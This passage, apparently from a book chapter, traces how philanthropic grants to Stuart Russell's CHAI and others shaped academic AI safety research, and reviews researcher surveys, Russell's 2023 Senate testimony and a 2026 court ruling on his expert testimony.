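Soon after the Puerto Rico conference, Musk announced his $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute. The institute invited researchers to apply for about $6 million of it. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), these were the first grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded.

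The institute chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants. Russell received $342,727 for a project on inferring human values from behaviour (Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*). Stanford researchers also won grants. Among them, Stefano Ermon, the assistant professor who later signed the Asilomar principles, worked on programs that can judge how uncertain they are, and Michael Webb studied how to keep AI's economic effects beneficial. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave Stanford about $1.3 million over four years for safety research by the computer scientist Percy Liang and his students.

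Open Philanthropy openly wanted to change the topic's reputation. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) lists "increasing the perceived legitimacy" of AI safety research among the programme's benefits, though staff weren't sure how large that benefit was or how much of it their money had produced. By then the institute had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the projects.

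Staff had also learned that Russell might have more influence over government funders than they had expected. An NSF official had contacted him, partly because of the 2015 letter, and Russell pressed for wording like the institute's in one of the agency's calls for proposals. By contrast, he had told GiveWell three years earlier that he thought government money would have to wait for a technical framework.

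Another lesson in the review is a reason not to assume that grantees had come to share the concern about AI catastrophe. Staff had become more worried that researchers would describe their existing work as relevant to safety and then carry on as before. Many of the grants lasted three years and averaged about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost. Applicants might add a paragraph about safety to a proposal for a grant of that size without changing what they believed.

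### What the CHAI grant was for

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch CHAI. It expected the centre to help newcomers learn about AI safety and to let established researchers spend more time on it. It also hoped that "a well-funded academic center at a major university" would secure the work's place within machine learning and AI. Its research on how philanthropists build new fields had suggested that successful attempts very often included new academic centres.

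The funder praised Russell's reputation and communication skills, and thought him more focused on these risks "than any comparably senior, mainstream academic of whom we are aware". It was unusually open about paying for his standing as well as his research.

The grant makes sense if Karnofsky wanted Russell's standing to persuade other researchers and no longer needed it to persuade himself. Otherwise it may seem odd, since he had decided that computer scientists weren't the experts on AI risk and that Bostrom and MIRI had thought about it the most.

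MIRI received much less. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support* (2016) describes a $500,000 grant made partly to recognize MIRI's early work on the value alignment problem. Technical advisers doubted that MIRI's highly theoretical research would reduce the risk much, and thought it unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Prestige therefore doesn't fully explain the gap, and we can't tell from the two grants how much a Berkeley professorship affected funding.

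When Russell founded CHAI, he already had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, about $280,000 from DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. He had also asked the NSF for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. But most of the money he had was already committed, and he didn't plan to announce a centre without substantial new funding. Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else likely to provide it soon. CHAI probably wouldn't have opened in 2016 without Open Philanthropy's grant, but Russell would have been working on the problem anyway.

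Open Philanthropy recorded a forecast with the grant, giving a 50 per cent chance that in two years both CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the foundation's technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation in the field. The grant came to $1.1 million a year, so to reach $2 million CHAI would need nearly $900,000 a year from elsewhere, unless it spent the grant early.

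Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published the forecast's outcome. The forecast was a poor test of whether CHAI had won academic legitimacy, because one part concerned only spending and a single adviser chosen by the funder could satisfy the other.

Open Philanthropy continued its support in 2019, adding $200,000 for CHAI's graduate students and postdocs. That November it also gave $705,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a separate organisation, for its work with CHAI, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)*. In January 2021 it renewed CHAI's funding with $11,955,246 over five years, a figure the funder updated in 2024, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The renewal was worth about $2.4 million a year, more than twice the original rate, and brought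 the three direct grants to CHAI to a total of $17.7 million.

### The charge of a manufactured consensus

Some social scientists think this money has distorted science. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) argues that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future have merged into one "epistemic community", with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. It looks at online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argues that the community's recruitment and research reinforce each other.

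They illustrate this with an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, takes a job building language models, and spends her spare time on safety papers posted to the community's forums. She eventually realises that the people who shaped her career are also shaping how companies, universities and governments think about AI.

Ahmed and her co-authors describe how a community sustains itself, which it could do whether or not its beliefs were true. They note that academic research groups have begun to attract large donations, but they don't test whether a donation changed any professor's opinion.

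In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed said that some computer science professors had accepted money from the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, to release them from teaching for a semester. Ahmed said they thought of it as just another grant and didn't look into the ideology behind it. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue containing the study, said the study showed "a very deliberate effort to change the course of science".

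Metcalf is right that it was deliberate, since Open Philanthropy said so when it founded CHAI. But the donor doesn't seem to have bought the agreement of Ahmed's professors. If they didn't know what he believed, they can't have adopted his views to please him. Grants like these make a field look larger without changing many minds, like the relabelled projects that worried Open Philanthropy. The critics' own review process was also rather closed. They had struggled to publish papers about power in AI elsewhere, so the contributors to the issue reviewed one another's work.

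A related criticism is that nobody outside the circle of donors and researchers checks its beliefs. In their chapter *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff call work on extreme AI risk an elite-led project and say that its closeness to major donors helps to explain its rise. They also note that some of the harms it aims to prevent may only appear in the future. A charity can learn from a trial that the malaria drug it backs is useless, but donors and researchers who are wrong about superintelligence could go on agreeing with one another for decades.

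Independent checks on the research would help. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. The study was a small pilot coded by one person and had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that donors are to blame or that ordinary machine learning research does better.

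### How close the funder was

The people involved knew each other well. When Open Philanthropy contributed to the Future of Life Institute's grants, it disclosed that one applicant was its paid scientific adviser. Another of its advisers, Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, joined the panel that reviewed the proposals. He argued for 11 of them to reach the second round, and four eventually received money. MIRI had submitted two proposals, and its executive director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Luke Muehlhauser had asked the sociologist Scott Frickel how intellectual movements succeed when he was MIRI's director, and by then he was working for GiveWell.

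Steinhardt is the clearest case of overlap between the funder and the professors. He advised Open Philanthropy as a Stanford student, represented it in Puerto Rico, became an assistant professor at Berkeley, and signed the extinction statement in 2023. The Center for AI Safety received support from Open Philanthropy in April 2023 and published the statement in May. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* lists another $1,866,559 to the center that October. Open Philanthropy funded both CHAI and the Center for AI Safety, and Steinhardt once advised it, so CHAI's research, the extinction statement and Steinhardt's signature are not fully independent signs of concern.

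Open Philanthropy also recommended $17,000 for the publicity firm Press Shop to promote Russell's book, *Human Compatible*. The sum was much smaller than the grants to CHAI, and authors often hire publicists. Still, someone reading an admiring interview with Russell would probably not guess that a funder of his research centre had also contributed to the book's publicity.

### Russell spoke before the money came

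None of this can explain why Russell raised the alarm in the first place, because he did so before the grants:

| Date | What Russell did | Grants for his safety work |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Warned a London audience about superintelligent AI | |
| February 2014 | Told GiveWell that his field was neglecting the risk | |
| May and November 2014 | Published the article with Hawking and the comment on Edge | |
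| 2015 | Signed the research letter in January | $342,727 from the Future of Life Institute |
| 2016 | Founded CHAI | $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy |
| 2019 | Published *Human Compatible* | $200,000 for CHAI |
| 2021 | | $11,955,246 for CHAI |
| 2023 | Signed the pause letter and the extinction statement | |

Open Philanthropy's predecessor began investigating AI risk in January 2014, two months after the London talk. By February, Russell had some connection to fundraising, as he was on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which hoped to find more money for research on AI risk. But as a tenured professor with a famous textbook, he had easier ways to raise money than telling his colleagues that their goals were dangerous.

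The money could still have influenced what Russell said afterwards. Once CHAI depended on a foundation that was worried about AI, he would have found it awkward to say that the danger was exaggerated. There is little sign that he wanted to, and he hasn't simply followed people close to the funder. In 2016 Karnofsky thought that government regulation of AI would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive at that stage. Russell later called for governments to certify models, and this year he criticised a proposal from the leaders of Anthropic, which Amodei runs.

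If donations bought endorsements, one would also expect the professors who received them to have signed the strongest warnings. Russell and Anca Dragan, a founding member of CHAI, signed the extinction statement. Pieter Abbeel, another founding member, did not, nor did Ermon or Liang at Stanford. The group is too small to prove much, but this pattern doesn't suggest that professors signed in return for funding. Money can also bias professors who reject the warning, since some of them have commercial interests in AI.

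I think selection is a more plausible problem than bribery.

Open Philanthropy looked for a senior professor who already shared its concern, and gave Russell a centre, students and some publicity. This did not make his judgement any better or worse than it was in 2013. But outsiders who judge opinion in the field by counting papers, centres and interviews will overestimate how many professors agree with him, because nobody was making comparable grants to professors for being unworried.

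Dependence on one donor could also keep people quiet. Carla Zoe Cremer's 2021 post *Democratising Risk* describes the trouble she and Luke Kemp had publishing a paper that criticised the study of existential risk. She writes that they lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over, among other things, whether funders would turn against them and their institutions. This is one side's account, and it concerns existential risk institutes, not Berkeley's computer science department. Russell could lose all his grants and keep his post, but CHAI's postdocs and students have no such protection, so their agreement with the centre's outlook is weaker evidence than his.

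The donor's influence on the field has since weakened. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as national institutes in several countries began to pay for work that had relied on a single donor. Investors have also put about $268 million into safety start-ups, and unlike a foundation, they expect a return.

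## How machine learning researchers responded

Open Philanthropy's staff gauged AI researchers' opinions from 25 conversations, a conference and the signatures on a cautiously worded letter. A survey can reach many more researchers, including those who never sign letters or talk to funders, but the answers depend heavily on the question. Russell made this complaint in 2016 after Oren Etzioni polled some of the field's most senior members.

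### Etzioni's poll

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a questionnaire they sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about when machines would reach roughly human level and what risks might follow. Etzioni complained that surveys of this kind were Bostrom's main source of data on when human-level AI would arrive, and set out to conduct his own survey.

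In March 2016 AAAI emailed Etzioni's anonymous survey to 193 of its Fellows, a title it gives for a long record of significant contributions to AI. The single question repeated Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* lists the 80 replies:

- In the next 10 years: nobody.
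- In 10 to 25 years: 7.5 per cent, or 6 people.
- In more than 25 years: 67.5 per cent, or 54 people.
- Never: 25 per cent, or 20 people.

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September. The headline was that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away was too far off to foresee.

Russell and Allan Dafoe, then an assistant professor of political science at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had taken that as a sign that Russell saw no danger. They compared this to ignoring climate change because its worst effects are decades away. They added that Etzioni's headline could just as easily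 have been that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

They were right that a question about dates can't show how many Fellows saw a danger. But the figure they offered instead also covered outcomes much milder than catastrophe. They wrote that more than half of the highly cited researchers in Bostrom's survey saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The blog Slate Star Codex, which compared several of these surveys, gives that group's figures as 13 per cent for "on balance bad" and 8 per cent for existential catastrophe. The figure for catastrophe was 18 per cent in Bostrom's full sample, which included people from conferences on the philosophy of AI and on artificial general intelligence.

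Etzioni responded on 2 November but did not explain how a question about timing could measure danger. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said that all three of them agreed on judging claims about AI risk by data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. They still differed on many details, he wrote, "but time will tell".

### Russell's argument in a questionnaire

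By then Dafoe had helped run a survey that did ask about danger. The lead researcher was Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in the city of Berkeley that isn't part of the university. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that in May and June 2016 the team contacted 1,634 authors from the two main machine learning conferences, and that 352 (21 per cent) replied. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and received 738 replies. In October 2023 it ran the survey again, adding four more conferences and journals, and received 2,778.

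In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, some respondents read the same passage, which begins "Stuart Russell summarizes an argument for why highly advanced AI might pose a risk". The passage is an abridged extract from "Of Myths and Moonshine". AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording.

The extract leaves out Russell's point that a machine connected to the world's infrastructure could do irreversible harm. The worst outcome in it is a solution that "may be highly undesirable". A researcher could therefore call the problem important while thinking mainly of a badly designed recommendation system.

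The 2016 percentages below are as reported by Slate Star Codex, whose author disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend. The others come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

| Response to Russell's argument | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| Not an important problem | 19% | 14% | 9% |
| Moderately important | 31% | 24% | 32% |
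| Very important | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| **Working on it today is less or much less valuable than working on other AI problems** | 63% | 40% | 30% |
| **As valuable** | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| **More or much more valuable** | 8% | 27% | 31% |

The share of researchers who gave Russell's problem one of the top two ratings of importance rose from 39 per cent in 2016 to 58 per cent in 2022, then slipped to 54 per cent in 2023. The whole rise came before ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement. The letters of 2023, the bluntest warnings professors had yet signed, don't seem to have won Russell's argument much extra support among his colleagues. The 2023 survey covered extra venues, but Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that respondents from the old and new venues had similar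 opinions.

Russell may have had more influence on the earlier rise. Between 2016 and 2022 he published *Human Compatible*, rewrote the opening of the textbook and built up CHAI. But deep learning also advanced enormously in those years, and the survey results can't be used to separate his influence from the effect of those advances.

Researchers who thought the problem more valuable to work on than others were always a minority. AI Impacts summarised the 2016 results as "broad support among ML researchers for the premises and conclusions" of arguments about AI safety. That is fair for the premises, but it's hard to see support for the conclusions when 63 per cent thought the work less valuable than other research.

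By 2023, 31 per cent of researchers rated work on the problem as more valuable than work on other AI problems, 30 per cent rated it less valuable, and the rest rated it about the same. The typical researcher now considered it an ordinary AI problem. This is close to what academic legitimacy means, since a topic can be a proper subject for research without being anyone's priority. The shift towards this view is the clearest change across the three surveys.

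Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex was puzzled that people could accept the argument without making it a priority, and compared them to people who agree that they ought to give more to charity but don't. Some may have had the better reason that they doubted anyone could make progress on the problem yet, since 57 per cent of the researchers surveyed in 2023 thought it was harder than other problems in AI. Others may have thought the dangerous systems were too far off. In the 2016 survey, the combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years.

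Researchers came to respect the problem more, but their estimates of the probability of disaster did not rise. In all three surveys, they estimated how good or bad the long-run effect of such machines would be, and the median probability they gave to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5 per cent each time. The mean fell from 14 per cent in 2022 to 9 per cent in 2023. In 2023, 55 per cent said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Respondents could hold that view and still see merit in Russell's argument, since Russell himself often complained about Terminator imagery.

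These figures don't measure the effect of Russell's name, because everyone who answered the question saw it. Some may have agreed more readily because they had learned AI from his book, and others may have been put off because they associated him with alarm. AI Impacts could have tested this by removing the name from half of the questionnaires, since it already varied the wording of several other questions between respondents.

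### Dietterich's objection to the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He had signed the 2015 research letter and wanted funding for careful analysis of each risk and benefit, but he didn't think most respondents were doing that analysis when they entered a number.

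His most specific complaint was that some questions told respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine better than people at every task. A researcher might think there is a 50 per cent chance of that, and a 10 per cent chance of disaster if it happens. She would put the overall risk from such machines at 5 per cent but answer the question with 10 per cent, so a journalist who left out the assumption would report twice the risk she believes in.

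This is a good reason to read the question about long-run effects carefully, but it doesn't explain the result that made headlines. Each respondent also answered one of three questions, none of which included the assumption, about human extinction or an equally severe and permanent loss of human power. The median answers to the three questions in 2023 were 5, 10 and 5 per cent.

The 10 per cent in the middle does lend Dietterich some support, though. It was for a question about disaster caused by *human inability to control* AI, whereas the first question, which got 5 per cent, covered disaster from AI advances of any kind. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause a disaster, so it can't be more likely than AI disaster overall. Different people answered the two questions, but the same gap had appeared in 2022, so chance is not a very convincing explanation. More likely, respondents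 gave a higher number because the mention of lost control brought a vivid story to mind.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it invited speculation about extinction without giving any mechanism. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, did not respond to her invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected the survey would attract junior people with fewer emails to answer, and noted that it left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

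In *FAQ*, Grace responds in detail to the objection that people worried about AI were more likely to answer the survey. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Her strongest evidence comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines, and so had no obvious reason to seek out the survey. Their median answer was also 5 per cent.

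Mitchell was partly right about seniority, since authors with over 1,000 citations were only 69 per cent as likely to take part in the survey as the average person contacted. But this probably made little difference to the results, because 56 per cent of respondents with at least 10,000 citations put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more, compared with 58 per cent of all respondents.

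Scientific American also raised the issue of funding, since Open Philanthropy and other funders close to effective altruism had paid for some of AI Impacts' work. Grace answers that much of the survey's money went on paying respondents $50 each to reduce bias, which would make little sense if the aim were a biased result. That is a reasonable defence of how the team collected answers, but it doesn't address the choice of subject, because a funder worried about extinction can support people who already want to ask about it.

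Grace concedes that the forecasts are rough and often inconsistent. She thinks they matter because people, including Karnofsky, used to assume that nobody working in AI was worried. The surveys are enough to show that this assumption is false, whatever the exact percentage.

Surveys with other wordings found less concern, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues acknowledge. In a 2019 survey of 524 machine learning authors, the median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2 per cent. In 2022, 36 per cent of 327 computational linguists agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64 per cent disagreed. In 2023 the polling firm Generation Lab asked 216 computer science professors where "we will land with AI in the end"; 72 per cent were optimistic and 17 per cent pessimistic.

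The professors could be optimistic and still take the risk seriously. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more.

### Which messengers researchers preferred

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns tried to find out which introductions to AI safety appeal to machine learning researchers. They recruited about 28 people at random from the authors at three leading conferences and had each rate eight pieces on how much they liked, agreed with and learned from them.

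Jacob Steinhardt's series of blog posts, "More Is Different for AI", came first. A talk on researchers' opinions by Gates, one of the organisers, came second. Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", the source of the extract in AI Impacts' surveys, came fifth, roughly level with a piece by John Schulman of OpenAI. A talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power came last, though effective altruists tend to admire it. In their comments, respondents said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence, and that they disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear.

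Steinhardt's piece did better than Russell's, although Russell was more famous and Steinhardt was then an assistant professor, so fame did not decide the result. But the study can't separate the effect of the author from that of the style, because people with technical jobs had written most of the technical pieces. Russell's essay was also eight years old and contained no experiments. Both men were Berkeley professors, so comparing them doesn't show what a professorship adds. Everyone read the pieces in an order the organisers had set, so reactions to the early ones may have affected opinions of the later ones.

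Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) came closer to a proper experiment. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 replied. He randomly assigned each participant one of four readings: an excerpt from "Of Myths and Moonshine", an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, as a baseline, a Wired article that did not discuss the subject. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading.

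The researchers received Russell's excerpt best, but none of the readings shifted their beliefs significantly. Only 87 people got past the reading stage, or about 22 for each text, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. Field also compared different texts, not the same text under different names. Still, if a few paragraphs by a famous professor could convert many experts on the spot, the results should have shown some sign of it.

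Some 77 per cent of Field's respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, presumably because they thought the subject deserved attention but its loudest advocates exaggerated.

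Field found that 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, although the idea was a step in Russell's 2014 argument. Some may have accepted the idea without knowing the term, since 51 per cent of respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. People who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which corresponds to about 5 per cent of the variation in their answers. Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the research.

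Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, Germany, talked about AI safety with between 100 and 200 academics, most of them PhD students, over several years. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022), he writes that they were more open to it than he had expected. He found that they took him less seriously when he opened with the risk of extinction than when he started with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of understanding what a neural network is doing. After starting with a technical problem, he could bring up extinction half an hour later.

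Postdocs and professors were the quickest to dismiss Hobbhahn. He offers several explanations, including that their status depended on their existing research and that they had seen earlier hype collapse. He had met only a handful of professors, and AI Impacts' much larger sample suggests a smaller difference between senior researchers and others. In 2023, 48 per cent of respondents with at least 20 years in their field gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, compared with 58 per cent of all respondents.

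Hobbhahn's experience is more informative about junior researchers, who knew that working on AI safety could make it harder to publish or be taken seriously. So eight years after Russell's first warnings, a senior professor's endorsement had not removed the career risk, at least for the mostly European students Hobbhahn met. Even those who agreed the problem was serious rarely changed what they worked on, and many preferred to relabel their existing research as safety work. Open Philanthropy had worried about the same thing among the first grantees.

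Hobbhahn also noticed that PhD students and postdocs tended to ignore blog posts but read papers, even ones that had not been peer-reviewed. He recommends three texts to send them, two of which Steinhardt co-wrote, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety". A list of problems that students could soon start working on probably mattered more to this audience than a famous person's signature.

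Some academics disliked the people promoting the idea more than the idea itself. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics considered alignment and the community around it "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". This is compatible with the survey results, because AI Impacts asked researchers to judge a paragraph of technical reasoning attributed to a colleague, and they could approve of the paragraph without wanting anything to do with the movement.

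### What worries researchers most

A team at University College London avoided leading questions by asking over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3.4 per cent of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common concern, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. Four per cent mentioned alignment and control, and 1 per cent mentioned people losing their power or sense of purpose. Existential risk and these last two categories together account for less than a tenth of the answers, even if no answer was counted twice.

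Karanam's title gives the answer "Our survey suggests not", which repeats Etzioni's mistake. The team asked people for their greatest worry, but the title draws a conclusion about whether they were worried at all. A researcher who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction may well name misinformation, which is already happening. AI Impacts found a similar order in 2023 when it asked how much concern 11 possible problems deserved. False information came top, with 86 per cent rating it a substantial or extreme concern. Grace also puts the London survey's response rate at 4 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for hers.

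The London survey does show that few researchers think first of extinction when nobody has mentioned it. This supports Dietterich and van Erven, who thought that AI Impacts' questions gave the subject more prominence than most of their colleagues would. It also suggests that most of the field would not have called for the risk to be "a global priority" without prompting, as signatories of the 2023 extinction statement did.

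A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports much higher estimates for a much broader kind of harm. Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Assuming no extra precautions, the panel gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, including 21.5 per cent for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Assuming practical safeguards, the panel still put five risks above 10 per cent.

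A "catastrophic" outcome here could mean over a million deaths, a financial loss of over $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. A severe cyberattack on the banking system might qualify without threatening anyone's survival. The panel also wasn't a sample of machine learning researchers. Many panellists co-wrote the paper, and its co-authors include the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky. Comparing these percentages with AI Impacts' 5 per cent therefore can't show that researchers have become more afraid of extinction.

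Another round of AI Impacts' survey would be better evidence. Grace ran one in 2024 and wrote in 2025 that the results were coming soon, but AI Impacts doesn't appear to have published them. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) compares the answers of 241 language models with those of human researchers, but still takes the human answers from the 2023 survey. The latest published figures on what the field thinks of Russell's argument are therefore three years old.

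## Whether professors' warnings moved lawmakers, courts and the public

Unlike AI researchers, most senators, jurors and members of the public can't judge Russell's argument for themselves, so they have more reason to rely on his credentials. A Senate subcommittee heard him in 2023, and in 2026 a federal judge had to decide how much he could tell a jury about AI catastrophe.

### The Senate hearing

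On 25 July 2023, eight weeks after the extinction statement, Russell testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's Dario Amodei testified with him, and all three had signed the statement.

In the official record of the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the chair, Richard Blumenthal, first introduced Russell as a professor whose publications and testimony had shaped regulation such as the EU's AI Act. He later listed Russell's degrees from Oxford and Stanford, his Berkeley posts and an adjunct professorship in neurological surgery, but didn't mention his textbook. No senator questioned Russell's credentials or asked any of the witnesses how likely extinction was.

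In his opening statement, Russell asked how people could keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves, but he didn't use the word "extinction". He was blunter in his written testimony, where he warned that achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed people in every relevant way, would at the current level of understanding present catastrophic risks "up to and including human extinction" (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*).

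He supported ideas the senators had already discussed, including licensing, outside testing and a national agency, and added four proposals:

- People should have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine.
- No algorithm should be able to decide to kill people, particularly with nuclear weapons.
- Every system should have a kill switch, which must be activated if the system breaks into other computers or copies itself.
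- Regulators should force systems that break the rules off the market, for example for defaming real people or helping terrorists build biological weapons.

Russell thought the last proposal would also lead companies to fund safety research. By his figures, investors were putting about $10 billion a month into AGI start-ups, which no government agency could match. But a company might go out of business if it had to withdraw its product until it could prove the violation would never recur, so it would have a strong reason to spend its own money on understanding its systems.

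Russell admitted in writing that nobody knew how to draft a rule that would prohibit only the systems posing an existential risk. He instead proposed rules against bad behaviour that an inspector could recognise, and described them as necessary but not sufficient for safety. A senator could have supported most of them without believing that AI might kill everyone.

Blumenthal had clearly read Russell's written testimony. He quoted its story about Rutherford and "moonshine", and repeated Russell's joke that humanity had answered an email from approaching aliens with an out-of-office reply. He also cited Russell's recommendation when he asked whether the law should require a way to shut systems down. But before any witness spoke, he had said he wanted a regulatory agency and had listed licensing among the ideas gaining support. Russell's testimony may have strengthened that view, though the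 subcommittee had already held two hearings on AI. Blumenthal also didn't accept everything Russell had signed, saying of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen."

The other senators mostly asked about subjects other than catastrophe. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, named workers, children, consumers and national security as his priorities, and pressed Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic. Amy Klobuchar asked Russell about fake election videos. Marsha Blackburn asked him how musicians would make a living, and he replied that he wasn't an expert on copyright and suggested a Berkeley colleague who was. The senators treated Russell as an authority on AI in general.

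Bengio gave the senators a reason to trust professors in particular, saying that many academics have no commercial ties and need to protect their reputations to continue their careers.

### What became of the proposals

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a law under which an independent body would license developers of advanced AI. The witnesses at their hearing that month were Microsoft's president, Nvidia's chief scientist and a law professor (Miller 2023, *Transcript*). That Congress ended in January 2025 without creating the body or the licensing system.

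In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report their largest training runs, a rule similar to the registration Russell had suggested. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's governor had already vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill that divided Berkeley and Stanford faculty.

Two of Russell's four proposals did better, but not because of the hearing. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. The European Commission had already included that duty in its 2021 draft. Russell wrote that he had given the early drafting team extensive analysis. He may have had some influence on the draft, but his own account and a senator's polite introduction are weak evidence. In November 2024 Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control any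 decision to use nuclear weapons. Russell had already noted in his testimony that both countries held this view.

### What a judge let Russell tell a jury

Elon Musk's lawsuit accused Sam Altman and OpenAI of breaking their promise to run OpenAI as a nonprofit. Musk's lawyers hired Russell as an expert witness, for $5,000 an hour according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. OpenAI's lawyers tried to keep him from testifying. They accepted his academic credentials but argued that his opinions were personal views without scientific authority, the Bay Area news site Local News Matters reported.

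In an American federal court, an expert must be qualified, and the expert's opinion must be relevant and reliable. A judge can also exclude evidence if the danger of unfairly prejudicing the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. In March 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found Russell qualified, noting that he had studied AI for nearly fifty years. She then ruled on his four opinions one by one in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026):

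| Russell's opinion | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Allowed | Relevant to Musk's case |
| Without more work on understanding and controlling it, AI presents substantial risks | Allowed | Relevant to Musk's case |
| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks | Allowed | His experience, and evidence of massive investment |
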